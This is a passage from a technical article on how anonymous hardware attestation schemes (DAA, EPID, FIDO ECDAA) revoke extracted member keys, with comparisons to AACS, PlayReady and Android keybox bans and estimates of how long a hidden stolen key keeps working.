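When nobody has recovered the key, EPID offers the most other ways to revoke, and ECDAA offers the fewest. FIDO servers therefore depend more on the private-key list than EPID verifiers do, although only Intel specifies who publishes the list and how verifiers can tell whether it is current.

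### What is in use in 2026

Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016), in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, reported that manufacturers had implemented direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in millions of chips and that Intel used a variant in SGX, a processor feature that runs software in protected memory. Jeudy and Sanders (2026), in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, reported that billions of chips have EPID and that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standardised it.

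These figures count chips that can make anonymous signatures, but far fewer may actually do so. A key fused into a processor stays there even if no service uses it, and Intel has since moved from EPID towards attestation that identifies the chip. The effort to fit DAA into the internet's general attestation architecture has also stalled, because the draft by Birkholz and colleagues expired during its working group's last call for comments.

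W3C's standard for website logins leaves out anonymous attestation, but the FIDO Alliance's certification programme still covers the ECDAA algorithms. The Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Allowed Cryptography List* (2026), a review draft from May, includes three versions of ECDAA, one rated at 112 bits of security, the minimum for any new addition to the list, and two at 128 bits. The list omits the version on the weak curve that the Alliance has warned against.

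An algorithm's inclusion in this list is weak evidence that it is used. Certifiers consult the list to rate the strength of a device's cryptography, and the FIDO Alliance warns that a listed algorithm isn't necessarily allowed in any FIDO protocol.

### Do post-quantum versions keep the list?

All three systems depend on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms, which a large, reliable quantum computer could find. The FIDO Alliance notes that longer keys would not prevent this. With such a computer, an attacker could calculate a chip's key from the base and pseudonym in a single signature, without physical access to the chip.

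Cryptographers designing versions of EPID to resist such an attack have kept the private-key list. Jeudy and Sanders write that all later work has followed Brickell and Li's original model in including one. In their own scheme, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), an entry is still the chip's secret, but the test is different because the signature contains a small random error.

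To sign, the chip picks a random seed and hashes it to get a multiplier. It multiplies this by its secret, adds a small error and includes the result in the signature. The verifier multiplies the same multiplier by each listed secret and rejects the signature if any product is close enough to the chip's result for the error to explain the difference.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 101 and errors of at most 2. If the multiplier is 37 and the chip's secret is 5, the product is 185, which is 84 modulo 101. The chip adds an error of 1 and sends 85. A verifier with 5 on its list computes 84, finds a difference of 1 and rejects the signature. If its list contained 8 instead, it would compute 94, find a difference of 9 and let the signature pass.

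With numbers this small, about one honest signature in twenty would match a listed secret by accident. The real scheme replaces the single numbers with polynomials that have many coefficients, and the verifier rejects a signature only if the difference is small in every coefficient, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely.

A private-key entry also adds much less overhead than a signature-based one in this scheme. Each extracted key on the private-key list adds one multiplication and one comparison to the verifier's work, and nothing to the signature. A signature is about 118 kilobytes before any proofs about suspect signatures, and each entry on the signature-based list adds roughly 5 more, so the total is about 170 kilobytes with ten entries and about 5.3 megabytes with 1,000. This is a large improvement on earlier post-quantum designs, since the best hash-based one needs 11.8 megabytes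 and nearly 90 seconds to sign against 1,000 entries.

Jeudy and Sanders include the private-key list only for compatibility with earlier EPID systems. They call it "very unclear" how anyone fills such a list in practice, since only the chip holds its secret and so only the chip can revoke it. The exception is when the issuer provisions keys in bulk and keeps copies. Otherwise, someone must extract a key and then hand it over or let it leak before it can be listed.

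## What has to be done once an extracted key is in hand?

Once someone has extracted a chip's member key and a copy has reached the keeper of the revocation list, the keeper first has to check whether it is a real member key. The key then has to reach every verifier, and the issuer has to make sure that the thief can't obtain a new one.

### Checking that the key is real

Any number of the right size could be a member key. The credential settles the matter, because only the issuer can make one. In DAA, the credential on the two key halves f0 and f1 consists of three numbers, A, e and v, and it is genuine if

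A^e · R0^f0 · R1^f1 · S^v = Z (mod n).

The other values, R0, R1, S, Z and n, are all in the issuer's public key, so anyone can do this calculation.

For a small example, suppose the key is a single number f instead of two halves, and the issuer's public values are n = 77, R = 16, S = 4 and Z = 37. The stolen key is f = 7, and its credential is A = 64, e = 13 and v = 3. Modulo 77, 64^13 is 36, 16^7 is 58 and 4^3 is 64. Their product is 37, which equals Z, so the key is genuine. If someone reports the key as 8 with the same credential, the product is 53 and the check fails.

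The checker must also confirm that e is a prime in the agreed range. If e could be 1, a forger could pick any key and compute a matching A by division. In the example, A = 60 and e = 1 would make the false key 8 pass. With a larger e, the forger would have to take a root, which only the issuer can do when n is large. In Camenisch's scheme, e is a 368-bit prime just above 2^367.

An EPID credential also has three parts, A, x and y. To make A, the issuer multiplies g1, h1^f and h2^y and raises the product to the power 1/(x + γ), where γ is its secret key. Raising A to the power x + γ would give back the product, but a revocation authority separate from the issuer doesn't know γ. It does know w, which is g2^γ and part of the group's public key. A pairing, written e( , ) below, allows the authority to apply the power x + γ to g2 instead of A. It therefore tests whether

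e(A, g2^x · w) = e(g1 · h1^f · h2^y, g2).

If the two sides are equal, the authority in Brickell and Li's scheme adds f to the list without the credential. Anyone with the complete key could run the same test, but verifiers who see only f cannot, so they have to trust the authority. A DAA verifier, by contrast, can check each entry that comes with its credential.

An extracted key may come without its credential. An attack on a TPM alone, for example, would give f0, f1 and v, but not A and e, which the host computer stores. The key alone is still enough to recognise signatures. The authority can also confirm that the key is real by finding a match among signatures that verifiers have already accepted, because each of those signatures included a proof that the signer had a credential on the same key. Intel's EPID software has a function that tests one key against one signature. It would work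 here, although Intel provides it for devices with too little memory for a long revocation list.

The issuer's joining records may help too. A DAA issuer uses one fixed base for all chips, so it can match a reported key to its records with one calculation. A FIDO issuer picks a new base for each device, so it would need a separate calculation for every device it has admitted, assuming it kept the bases and the results. In Brickell and Li's joining protocol, the key f alone can't be matched to a record, because the device sends h1^f · h2^y', where y' is a random secret, and for every possible f some y' would give the same result.

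A key that matches no saved signature may be fake, or it may come from a chip whose signatures nobody kept. Listing a fake key would almost certainly not ban any real chip, since in a 256-bit group a made-up number has about a one in 10^68 chance of matching any of a billion chips. But each entry adds an exponentiation to every signature check, so an authority that accepted unconfirmed keys would let pranksters slow down all its verifiers. It would be worse to list a wrong number in place of the real key, perhaps through a copying error, because the authority would think it had revoked the stolen key while that key still worked.

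### Getting the list to verifiers

According to Intel's *If You Choose iKGF as Your Issuer*, the EPID software kit includes tools for creating requests for the issuer to update the revocation lists.

Publishing a key also exposes it to more people. A DAA entry that includes the credential is a complete working key, so anyone who reads it can sign as the compromised chip to verifiers that haven't updated their lists. An EPID entry is safer because it contains f but not the credential, which is also needed to sign and which the chip's signatures don't reveal.

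ECDAA entries also leave out the credential, but this gives less protection. Raising an ECDAA credential to a random power produces another valid credential on the same key, and every signature contains one of these. Anyone who has an old signature from the chip therefore needs only the key from the RogueList to sign as that chip. Once the key is public, many more people than the original thief could produce signatures that a server with an old list would accept.

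Intel's verifier software rejects any list with a lower version number than the last one it loaded. This stops an attacker from replacing a verifier's list with an earlier one that lacks the stolen key. Intel makes the program using the software responsible for confirming that the issuer authorised the list and for checking its version. The software can't detect that a newer list exists if nobody has downloaded it.

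An out-of-date signature-based list is easier to notice than an out-of-date private-key list, because the signer and the verifier must use the same version. Intel let companies using its online attestation service keep using a stored copy of the signature-based list until the service returned the status SIGRL_VERSION_MISMATCH, which meant that there was a newer one. Chips never receive the private-key list, so nothing fails when a verifier's copy is old, and the verifier accepts signatures that it should reject.

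The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2025) explains how the RogueList reaches servers, which FIDO's ECDAA specification does not. The Alliance publishes a signed file with an entry for each model of authenticator, its term for a device that holds login keys. A model's entry can include the web address of a RogueList and a hash of that list. Any change to the list changes the hash, so the Alliance then has to publish a new version of the signed file. The file's serial number goes up by one with each version, and the file gives a date by which the next version will appear.

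FIDO servers can therefore check that a RogueList is genuine and reasonably current. The latest version of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (January 2026) also has a separate section on the RogueList entry.

Each entry contains only the member key and the date the entry takes effect. Because the entry omits the credential, a server can't check it for itself. The FIDO Alliance lets each server's operator decide whether to use the service and how often to look for updates.

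The Alliance plans to remove an entry if the device is "known to not be rogue any longer". This makes sense if the entry was a mistake, but a published key can't become secret again, and removing its entry would readmit every copy. It would be safer to keep the entry until verifiers no longer accept the issuer key behind the credential, and even then the issuer should refuse to certify the same member key again.

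Updates to the signed file can take a long time to reach servers. HCL Domino servers download it once a month, and only if an administrator has turned the download on, according to HCL Software's *Passkey Authenticator Metadata*. A revocation published the day after a download would not reach the server for about a month, unless the administrator fetched the file by hand.

Nevis, which makes login software, offers a local copy of the data as a workaround for customers who can't upgrade right away. Older releases can't read the current FIDO file because, according to Nevis' *FIDO2 authenticator metadata*, it uses a value they don't recognise. Nevis' *Local metadata workaround* warns that the local copy "goes stale silently". The server reads it once at start-up, can't detect that it has expired, and doesn't apply revocations published later. Nevis advises customers to ask for a new copy at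 least monthly and then restart the server.

These examples are only a rough guide to how quickly a RogueList would arrive. Domino, for instance, uses the file to name devices and to check other types of attestation.

### Stopping the thief from joining again

An attacker who can read a TPM's member key may also be able to read its endorsement key, in which case listing the member key isn't enough. In Camenisch's account of joining, the issuer encrypts a random number with the public half of the endorsement key, and the TPM proves its identity by decrypting it. A program with the private half can also decrypt the number, so it can pick a new member key, obtain a valid credential on it and keep signing with a key that isn't on any list.

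The issuer therefore has to block the endorsement key too. In *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, Ge and Tate put a broken TPM's secrets, including its endorsement key, on the revocation list once someone discovers the TPM and identifies it by that key. Verifiers can then reject its signatures, and the issuer can refuse it new credentials. An issuer that knows which chip is compromised can block its endorsement key without having the private half.

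If only the member key has been extracted, the issuer first has to work out which chip it belongs to. A DAA issuer can do this from its joining records, as described above. An EPID issuer can do it if it also has the credential, because it sent the device A and x at joining and may have kept them. With only the member key, f, an EPID issuer can't identify the device or stop it from joining again.

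The checks at joining may also limit the damage before anyone knows of the theft. A newly chosen key passes a DAA issuer's check against the rogue list, so only the issuer's limit on keys per TPM restricts how many the thief can obtain. If the issuer allows five keys and the owner has used one, the thief can obtain four.

The FIDO Alliance's rule is stricter and lets an issuer accept each endorsement key for only one successful join. If a device has already joined, a thief who steals its endorsement key can't use it to join again. But if the device hasn't joined yet, the thief can join first, and the issuer will then reject the real device. The issuer's check for revoked endorsement keys stops the thief only if someone has already reported the theft.

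These checks rely on a single issuer's records. The FIDO Alliance lets each device maker choose its own issuer, and Camenisch describes how a company's IT department could issue credentials to its own laptops. One TPM can hold credentials from several issuers, so a thief blocked by one issuer could try another. To prevent this, issuers would have to share their lists of blocked endorsement keys. The lists would need only the public halves of the keys, so sharing them wouldn't give anyone a working key, but it would reveal which chips the issuers had blocked.

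### Testing signatures that verifiers have already accepted

A thief may use a key for months before anyone lists it. Brickell and Li note that a verifier can test an old signature against any version of the private-key list, including one published later. The verifier can't do this with a later signature-based list, because the chip would have to supply new proofs.

For the private-key test, an EPID verifier needs to keep only the base and the pseudonym, about 64 bytes in total at the 128-bit security level. It also needs a record of what it gave the signer in return. Brickell and Li describe a server that issues a unique content protection key to each device with a valid EPID key. If the server stored the base and pseudonym with each content key, it could search these records when a stolen EPID key became known and withdraw the content keys issued to matching signers.

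A match doesn't show whether the thief or the owner made the signature, because both use the same key. Suppose the owner starts using a chip in January, a thief extracts its key in April, and the authority lists the key in September. All the signatures since January will match. The verifier could safely keep the signatures made before April if it knew when the theft took place, but an authority that has simply found the key online may not know. A FIDO entry gives only the date it takes effect, which may be much later than the theft. Without a reliable date, the verifier must either cancel some of the owner's transactions or leave some of the thief's in place.

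### The owner's loss of anonymity

Once the member key is public, the same test lets anyone who has kept a chip's signatures link them to one another, even if they were made with random bases. For example, a bank and a hospital that had both received attestations from the chip could compare records and find that the attestations came from the same device. If the bank knew the customer's name, the hospital could learn it too.

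Brickell and Li chose to accept this, writing, "We intentionally design this feature to penalize the revoked platform." They argue that the issuer can't use the penalty to invade someone's privacy, because the issuer doesn't know the chip's key and can't list it until an attacker has extracted and revealed it. They also expect revocation to be rare, since extracting a key from well-protected hardware takes a physical attack, and the theft or sale of a device isn't a reason to revoke its key.

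The argument about the issuer is sound if chips choose their own keys. It is weaker for bulk provisioning, where the issuer makes the keys and could trace devices without any attack if it kept copies. Owners can at least check whether their chip is on a published list without knowing the member key, by having the chip sign something and running the verifier's test on the signature.

Calling the loss of anonymity a penalty makes sense only if the owner extracted the key. Someone who breaks open their own chip to cheat a media service has taken a risk, and the threat of exposure might deter some people. But the deterrent would be weak, because a careful cheat could buy a separate device and never use it for anything private.

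An owner whose device was attacked doesn't deserve the penalty and may have been unable to prevent the attack, for example if someone stole the device or opened it during a repair. Second-hand devices are a particularly hard case, because Brickell and Li see no need to revoke a key when a device changes hands. A buyer who extracts and publishes the key exposes everything the seller signed, perhaps over many years. Resetting the device before the sale wouldn't help if, as in FIDO's outline, the key survives a factory reset.

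Leaving a victim's key off the list wouldn't fully restore their privacy, because the thief can already use the key to recognise the victim's signatures in any records the thief can obtain. Publishing the key gives everyone else the same ability. An authority could instead keep the list secret and test signatures for verifiers on request, but it would then have to be online for every transaction, which was one of the main objections to the Privacy CA.

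Replacing member keys regularly would limit the damage. If a chip joined again every year and erased its old key, an extracted key would expose at most a year of signatures. A DAA issuer could allow this, but a thief with a stolen endorsement key could exploit the same policy. A FIDO device joins only once, so a single key covers its whole life. If that key is published, services that kept the attestations can link all the accounts the device's owners registered with it.

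## How does an authority come to hold an extracted key?

The designers of anonymous attestation explained in detail what to do with an extracted key but wrote little about how anyone would obtain one. In Camenisch's account of the Privacy CA, an attacker extracts a key and distributes it, and then someone detects it and announces that it is rogue. For DAA, he refers only to keys "known to stem from rogue TPMs". In *Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Finney (2006) expected a global blacklist of TPM keys that people had "scraped and published", but didn't think anyone had worked out the operational details.

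An authority can have a key either because the key surfaced after someone extracted it or because the issuer has had a copy since making the chip.

### Waiting for the key to surface

The simplest case is a thief who publishes the key. The authority then only has to notice it, or hear from someone who has.

An authority may also find a key inside pirated software. A program that signs attestations by itself must contain the member key, so anyone who takes the program apart can recover it. Brickell and Li expect pirates to be more careful. In their example, a thief uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a content protection key from a server, then puts only the content key into a ripper, a program that copies protected films. An authority that takes the ripper apart finds the content key. The server's records may link that key to the thief's EPID signature, but they don't contain the member key.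 The authority can then add the signature to the signature-based list, but it has no key to add to the private-key list.

A seized counterfeit device helps an authority recover the key only if the device contains the key and the authority can read it. This may be easy if the counterfeiter stored the key in ordinary memory. If the key is in a well-protected chip, the authority has to carry out an attack much like the one the thief used to extract the key in the first place. A device that forwards every request to the counterfeiter's server doesn't contain the key.

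Researchers sometimes hand over extracted keys voluntarily. A team that reverse-engineered Widevine, Google's system for protecting streamed video, gave the companies concerned every key it had extracted so that they could revoke them. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* extracted attestation keys from an outdated Intel machine and used them in an imitation that a service supplying disc-decryption keys accepted as genuine. But a researcher's key usually comes from the researcher's own device, so listing it doesn't revoke keys that other people have extracted in the same way. The researcher's report is more useful as a warning that a whole model of device may be vulnerable.

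An authority could buy a key, or get it from an insider or a dissatisfied customer. This requires a seller who hands over the key itself, because someone who sells only signatures never has to show the key to the buyer. The authority could offer a reward, but it would have to be worth more to the informant than continued use of the key. The authority might also pay people to break open their own chips.

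### Copies kept by the issuer

An issuer that provisioned the member keys in bulk and kept copies may not need to wait for an extracted key to be recovered. It has no copies if the chips choose their own keys and join the group without revealing them to the issuer, which Brickell and Li made a privacy requirement in 2009.

An issuer that provisions keys in bulk knows them until it deletes its copies. Outsiders can't verify the deletion from signatures, because a chip signs the same way whether or not a copy of its key exists elsewhere.

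If police seize a device whose chip shows signs of tampering, an issuer that has kept copies of the member keys can look up the chip's serial number, find its key and add it to the private-key revocation list. For issuers without copies, Brickell and Li added a separate form of revocation to their 2007 scheme, in which the issuer recommends a chip for revocation and chips must prove they are not on the resulting list.

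If the issuer has kept copies of the keys, it can find the one behind a suspicious signature without knowing which device made it. It tests the signature against each copy, so the copies don't need to be labelled. But if the issuer only suspects that a clone exists, and has neither the chip nor a signature, it can't tell which key to list.

The same search can trace honest chips. The table below estimates the storage an issuer would need for 32-byte member keys and the time needed to test one signature against all of them. The CPU times assume lib25519's speed with a prepared base on one 2.8 GHz core, and the GPU times assume the rate that Xiong and colleagues reached on an A100. Both would be slower on a curve that supports pairings.

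| Chips in the group | Storage | One processor core | One A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 megabytes | 12 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 100 million | 3.2 gigabytes | 20 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1 billion | 32 gigabytes | 3.3 hours | 85 seconds |

An issuer could therefore trace almost any signature that a verifier passed to it, and owners could no longer rely on the published list to check whether anyone could trace them.

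The stored keys would also be worth stealing. According to Brickell and Li, a complete EPID private key, including the credential, takes up 129 bytes at the 128-bit security level. Complete keys for a billion chips would fit on a 256-gigabyte drive, and anyone who copied it could sign as any of those chips. An issuer could reduce the risk by storing only the member keys, without the credentials, so that a thief could trace the chips but not sign as them.

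### Revocation tokens held by a group manager

*Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation* (Boneh and Shacham, 2004) proposed a scheme that gives the issuer this power by design. Boneh and Shacham had attestation in mind, and mention Microsoft's NGSCB, an early plan for trusted hardware in personal computers. In verifier-local revocation, only verifiers receive revocation messages, as with the private-key lists in DAA and EPID.

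The schemes differ in what the revocation list contains and who holds that information before a revocation. In Boneh and Shacham's scheme, each member's private key consists of a group element A, which is also the member's revocation token, and a number x. Whoever generates the keys can keep all the tokens and revoke a member by sending its token to the verifiers. No one can sign with the token alone, because signing also requires x.

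To sign, the member derives two group elements, u and v, which anyone can calculate from the message and a random number in the signature. It picks a secret random exponent α and includes u^α and A·v^α in the signature. A verifier with the right token can divide A out of the second value to get v^α, then use a pairing to check that u and v were raised to the same power, without learning α.

For example, working modulo 23 again, let u be 3, v be 4, the token be 6 and α be 2. The signature contains 3^2 = 9 and 6·4^2 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23. A verifier with token 6 divides 4 by 6 and gets 16. Since 16 is 4 squared and 9 is 3 squared, the powers are the same and the token matches. With token 13, the division gives 18, which is 4 cubed, so the powers differ and the signature passes. The verifier can find the powers by trial in a group this small, but it needs the pairing in a real group.

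An EPID issuer also knows each chip's A, because it calculates A during joining. But an EPID signature contains only A·h2^a, where a is a new random number each time, and no companion value like u^α. Every chip's A would fit the same signature for some value of a, so knowing A doesn't help the issuer. Only f reveals a match, and the chip has not disclosed it.

The manager in Boneh and Shacham's scheme can revoke a member without waiting for a key to leak, if it knows which member to revoke. It can also find out who signed by testing a signature against every token. The scheme therefore protects signers from verifiers but not from a manager that keeps the tokens. An EPID issuer that kept bulk-provisioned keys would have much the same power.

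A manufacturer can also arrange to know only some of a chip's secrets. *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice* (Aumasson, 2016) describes a 128-bit root provisioning key and a 128-bit root seal key, which Intel fuses into processors with SGX. Intel doesn't know the seal key, so it can't work out any key that depends on it. A manufacturer could use the key it knows to recognise a joining chip, without being able to learn the chip's later secrets. It would then have to wait for an extracted key to surface, like any other issuer that uses blind joining.

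### What happened with disc encryption

Bans on extracted keys have a longer public history in content protection. AACS, the encryption system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, relies on secret device keys inside players. Its licensing body, AACS LA, can tell which keys belong to which players, so the system isn't anonymous. Disc producers ban a key by changing the encryption on new discs so that the key no longer opens them. An AACS LA spokesman quoted by CDRinfo, a technology news site, said each hardware player has its own set of keys, which can be revoked without affecting other players.

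*AACS*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes three ways an attacker can use stolen device keys. Publishing them lets everyone decrypt existing discs but shows the authority which keys to ban. The attacker can instead keep them secret and publish only title keys, each of which unlocks a single film, or run a website that accepts the encrypted header of any disc and returns its title key.

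AACS can use traitor tracing against a website that decrypts submitted headers with extracted device keys. The authority submits a fake header that only about half of all players can decrypt and sees whether the site returns a key. If it does, the site's device keys probably come from that half. The authority then divides the remaining suspects and repeats the test. If the site always returned the correct key when it could, finding one player among a billion would take about thirty rounds. The site's operator can make this harder by using several players' keys, refusing some requests or limiting who may submit them.

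The equivalent in anonymous attestation would be a service that sells signatures made with a cloned key. The authority could buy as many signatures as it liked, but calculating the key from them would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. Traitor tracing works in AACS because the authority already knows the keys and only has to find out which ones the site is using. An attestation issuer would know the keys only if it had kept copies, in which case it could identify the cloned key from one signature.

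A published key can also leave the authority unsure what to ban. In 2007, attackers released an AACS processing key, an intermediate value that a player derives from its device keys. Finney, quoted in Metzger's *AACS and Processing Key* (2007), pointed out that such a key gives little information about which device the attackers had cracked. In that case, the software players involved were known because the attackers had hardly hidden their work. DAA and EPID avoid this problem once a member key is public, because the authority can list the published key itself.

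AACS LA took about three months to complete its first ban. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), the first extracted player key appeared online in February 2007, and the first discs to exclude it were due on 22 May. Much of the delay came from the licensing agreement, which gave player manufacturers ninety days' notice to update their products. AACS LA said it had expired the keys of the affected software players in cooperation with their makers, and that owners could get new keys through an online update.

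The ban failed before the new discs officially went on sale, when SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its AnyDVD program to copy them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had banned all the known keys. Princeton CITP expected the authority to identify the player by examining AnyDVD, but disc producers would then have to wait another ninety days. At that rate, an attacker with four keys in reserve could continue for about a year.

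Later bans met similar responses. CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection* reported that AnyDVD could also open Blu-ray discs with the fourth version of the data AACS uses to exclude banned keys. CCC's *Full AACSess*, a talk description from a hacker conference, reports that AACS LA revoked the first keys quickly, but attackers regularly extracted new ones from software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware.

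The ninety-day delay is mostly specific to AACS. An attestation authority can send a new list over the internet, without giving manufacturers notice or pressing new discs. But SlySoft's tactic would work against any list of known keys, however quickly the authority distributed it. It might work better against anonymous attestation, where the authority couldn't tell that two signatures made with random bases came from the same reserve key.

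### Streaming services

Streaming systems can ban a device faster because the player has to contact a server. In PlayReady, Microsoft's system for protecting video, servers issue the licences that let a device decrypt a film. Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation* explains that the company adds clients to its revocation list after identifying them as compromised. Licence servers download the list periodically and refuse new licences to the clients on it.

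PlayReady clients identify themselves with certificates, so they aren't anonymous to the server. Microsoft can ban a certificate without having the matching private key, so evidence of misuse that includes the certificate may be enough. In DAA or EPID, evidence of misuse would contain only a base and a pseudonym.

Some PlayReady material became known because someone published it openly. Red Hot Cyber reported that certificates for SL3000, the level that protects 4K video, had appeared on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine by sending GitHub a takedown notice. A takedown makes further copying harder but doesn't disable existing copies, so revocation is still necessary. Since the source of the leak is unknown, pirates could have used the material privately before it appeared.

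Revocation may also leave the original weakness in place. Researchers used a compromised set-top-box certificate to show that mass piracy was possible at the French broadcaster CANAL+. The certificate remained valid until 12 August 2024, and the researchers said that revoking it had not fixed the underlying problem. In an anonymous system, a similar weakness would let attackers replace each listed member key with one from another chip.

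### Leaked Android key files

Like the keys used in anonymous chip attestation, Android's factory-installed attestation keys prove that a device is genuine. A file called a keybox contains the keys and their certificates. Devices in a batch share a key, but the batch isn't anonymous because every attestation comes with certificates that identify that key.

Barnes and Willden explain that Google supplied the batch keys that manufacturers had to install on devices with Android 8.0 or higher. Google can revoke these keys even if it kept no copies, because its public list identifies certificates by serial number. This method doesn't work for anonymous signatures, which contain no such number.

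Many keyboxes surface because people share them. The mobile security company Guardsquare (2026) says they circulate in forums, social network groups and add-on modules for modified phones. The people sharing them often change the location and file format to delay revocation. Once someone finds a publicly shared keybox, its serial numbers may end up on a revocation list.

According to A-SIT Plus, Google also looks for signs that a key has leaked and considers how many honest devices a ban would affect. It often acts quickly once people reuse a key on a large scale. Community reports suggest that traded keyboxes commonly last a few days to a couple of weeks before they are banned. The first AACS ban took much longer, but the evidence for keyboxes is anecdotal, and the period starts when a key becomes widely visible, which may be long after its extraction.

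There is less evidence about keys that stay private. Some sellers offer "VIP" keyboxes that supposedly remain valid for months or years. A-SIT Plus advises scepticism, partly because many keyboxes for sale are already revoked or soon will be. But the claims are consistent with how Google finds leaks, since a key that few people use gives it less to notice. Users of these keys are best placed to know how long they last, but have little reason to tell Google.

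Even this detection method would only partly work with anonymous attestation. Google can notice an unusual number of attestations under one certificate and ban the certificate without finding the keybox. With random bases, a thousand signatures from one cloned member key look like signatures from a thousand chips. An authority could still search forums and marketplaces for the key, but would find it only if someone had offered it there.

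Android 15 requires remote provisioning, which reduces Android's dependence on finding leaked keys. According to Android Police, Google issues short-lived certificates this way and can revoke them if the device turns out to be vulnerable. Each device therefore has to keep requesting new certificates from Google. A chip with an anonymous credential has no regular contact with its issuer after joining, unless the issuer makes it join again.

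## What protection is left while a stolen key stays secret?

If an extracted key never reaches an authority, verifiers keep accepting signatures made with it. Brickell and Li wrote in 2010 that if an attacker takes a device's key but never publishes it, "there is no way to revoke the key in DAA". EL Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues repeat the point in *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID*, and EPID's private-key list has the same limit. Better software wouldn't fix this, because the security definitions require verifiers to accept such signatures.

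### What the definition promises

In Brickell and Li's unforgeability game, the attacker can win only if every chip whose key it has is revoked. A referee keeps a record of these chips. The attacker fills in both revocation lists, which together must cover each of these chips by its key or by one of its signatures.

Suppose the attacker has keys 3 and 7, lists only key 3 and signs with key 7. The signature is valid, but the attacker hasn't won, because the lists leave out a chip in U. If the attacker lists both keys and still produces a valid signature, the scheme is broken. Brickell and Li prove that no practical attacker can do this. Their proof doesn't cover an attacker who signs with an unlisted key, as a thief does before anyone finds the stolen key.

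U is also complete in the game because the attacker must either get each key from the referee or report it. In practice, thieves don't report the keys they steal, so an authority has no such set to compare with its revocation list.

The correctness requirement is that any signature made with an unrevoked key must verify. A thief who runs the normal signing procedure with a stolen key that hasn't been revoked produces such a signature, so a verifier that rejected it would violate the definition. Jeudy and Sanders have the same requirement in their 2026 scheme.

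Brickell and Li's 2007 paper used a different kind of definition, based on an ideal system in which a trusted third party handles every request. At the start, each participant tells the third party whether the attacker controls it. But when a member signs, the third party checks only whether the revocation manager has revoked that member. If not, it tells the verifier that a legitimate member signed the message, even if it knows that the attacker controls that member.

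EL Kassem and colleagues reach the same result in a third framework. Their ideal verifier rejects signatures that match a listed key or a listed signature. If the issuer is honest, it also rejects signatures that trace to no member, and it protects honest members from forgeries in their name. A corrupt member's signature passes all these checks if neither the member's key nor any of the member's signatures is listed.

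No stricter definition could make verifiers reject a stolen key immediately if they can check only the signature. The thief has every secret that the chip uses to sign and can follow the same procedure, so any test that rejected the thief's signatures would reject the chip's just as often. Measures that work without a copy of the stolen key need other evidence, or a signature that reveals more.

The definition rules out making a new key from stolen ones, because a thief who could do so would win the game by listing all the stolen keys and signing with the new one. Every clone of a stolen key therefore depends on that key, and a single list entry would stop them all. A stolen key also doesn't expose other owners, because it can identify only its own signatures.

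### Using the key without shipping it

In Brickell and Li's film-ripper example, the program contains only a content key, so any number of people can use it while the member key never leaves the thief's computer.

The thief can also go back to the server for more content keys. With random bases, each request seems to come from a new device. If the authority found and withdrew one content key a month, the thief would need only twelve signatures a year to keep the ripper working.

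Princeton CITP pointed out that attackers had the same incentive to hold back their keys in AACS, the disc encryption system. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, every successful attack before the release of the AACS processing key had extracted title keys, which unlock single films, and no device keys had been compromised. Attackers may have extracted title keys more because it was easy than out of caution. Either way, they could share films without giving the authority a device key to ban.

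Attestation is usually a way to get something else, such as a content key, a login or access to data. A thief can often sell or share what the attestation obtained instead of the member key.

### Publish, sell or keep

The chance that the authority will recover a stolen key depends largely on how many people have it. Suppose each person with a copy has a 2% chance per year of letting it reach the authority, whether through carelessness, a quarrel or a reward, and that these chances are independent. With n people, the chance of recovery in a year is then 1 − 0.98^n. The table applies this to three of the thief's four choices. The 2% and the numbers of people are illustrative.

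| What the thief does | People with the key | Chance of recovery in one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the key | Anyone | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| Sells copies | 50 | 64% | 99% |
| Sells signatures | 3 | 6% | 26% |
| Uses it privately | 1 | 2% | 10% |

A thief who wants a stolen key to keep working has little reason to publish it. Publishing suits someone who wants to embarrass the manufacturer or let everybody use the key for a short time.

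Selling copies of a stolen key brings in money, but the seller loses control of the key. Buyers can resell it, and one careless buyer can get it revoked for everyone. A seller with many stolen keys could reduce this risk by giving each buyer a different one. Only two people would then hold each key, and its chance of recovery would fall to about 4% a year.

A thief who sells signatures can serve many more customers without sharing the key. The customer forwards the verifier's challenge, and the thief returns a signature on it. The signatures don't reveal the member key, but the thief has to advertise, take payments and keep a computer online, which gives investigators more leads. The 6% in the table leaves this out and may be too low.

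A thief who uses the key privately has no customers and doesn't need to advertise. The main risks to the key's secrecy are an insider, a break-in or a search for some unrelated reason. If the thief also owns the chip, there is no victim to report a theft.

Someone who uses a stolen key privately may not have to limit that use much either, because with random bases, heavy use of a member key doesn't single it out. By contrast, Princeton CITP predicted that AACS attackers would release title keys just slowly enough that the authority wouldn't think it worthwhile to ban their player.

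### How much one hidden key can sign

If a company runs fifty clones of one chip and each clone attests once an hour, the clones produce 50 × 24 × 400 = 480,000 signatures in 400 days. Verifiers accept every signature as long as the key is not on the revocation list and nothing else reveals the clones.

Suppose also that the authority has a 10% chance of recovering the key in any year, which is about what the 2% assumption gives if five employees have access to the key. The chance that the key stays hidden for the hardware's five-year service life is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the company will more likely than not still have a working key when the hardware is due for replacement. These inputs are also illustrative.

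The 41% counts a recovery in the last month as a success, although by then the clones have done nearly all their work. The average time for which the key works is more informative. If the chance of recovery is the same every day and adds up to a fraction p per year, the average over a five-year life is

(1 − (1 − p)^5) / (−ln(1 − p)) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.1, this gives about 3.9 years. The last column below multiplies the average by the 438,000 signatures that the fifty clones make each year.

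| Chance of recovery per year | Chance within five years | Average time the key works | Average number of accepted signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4.9 years | 2.1 million |
| 10% | 41% | 3.9 years | 1.7 million |
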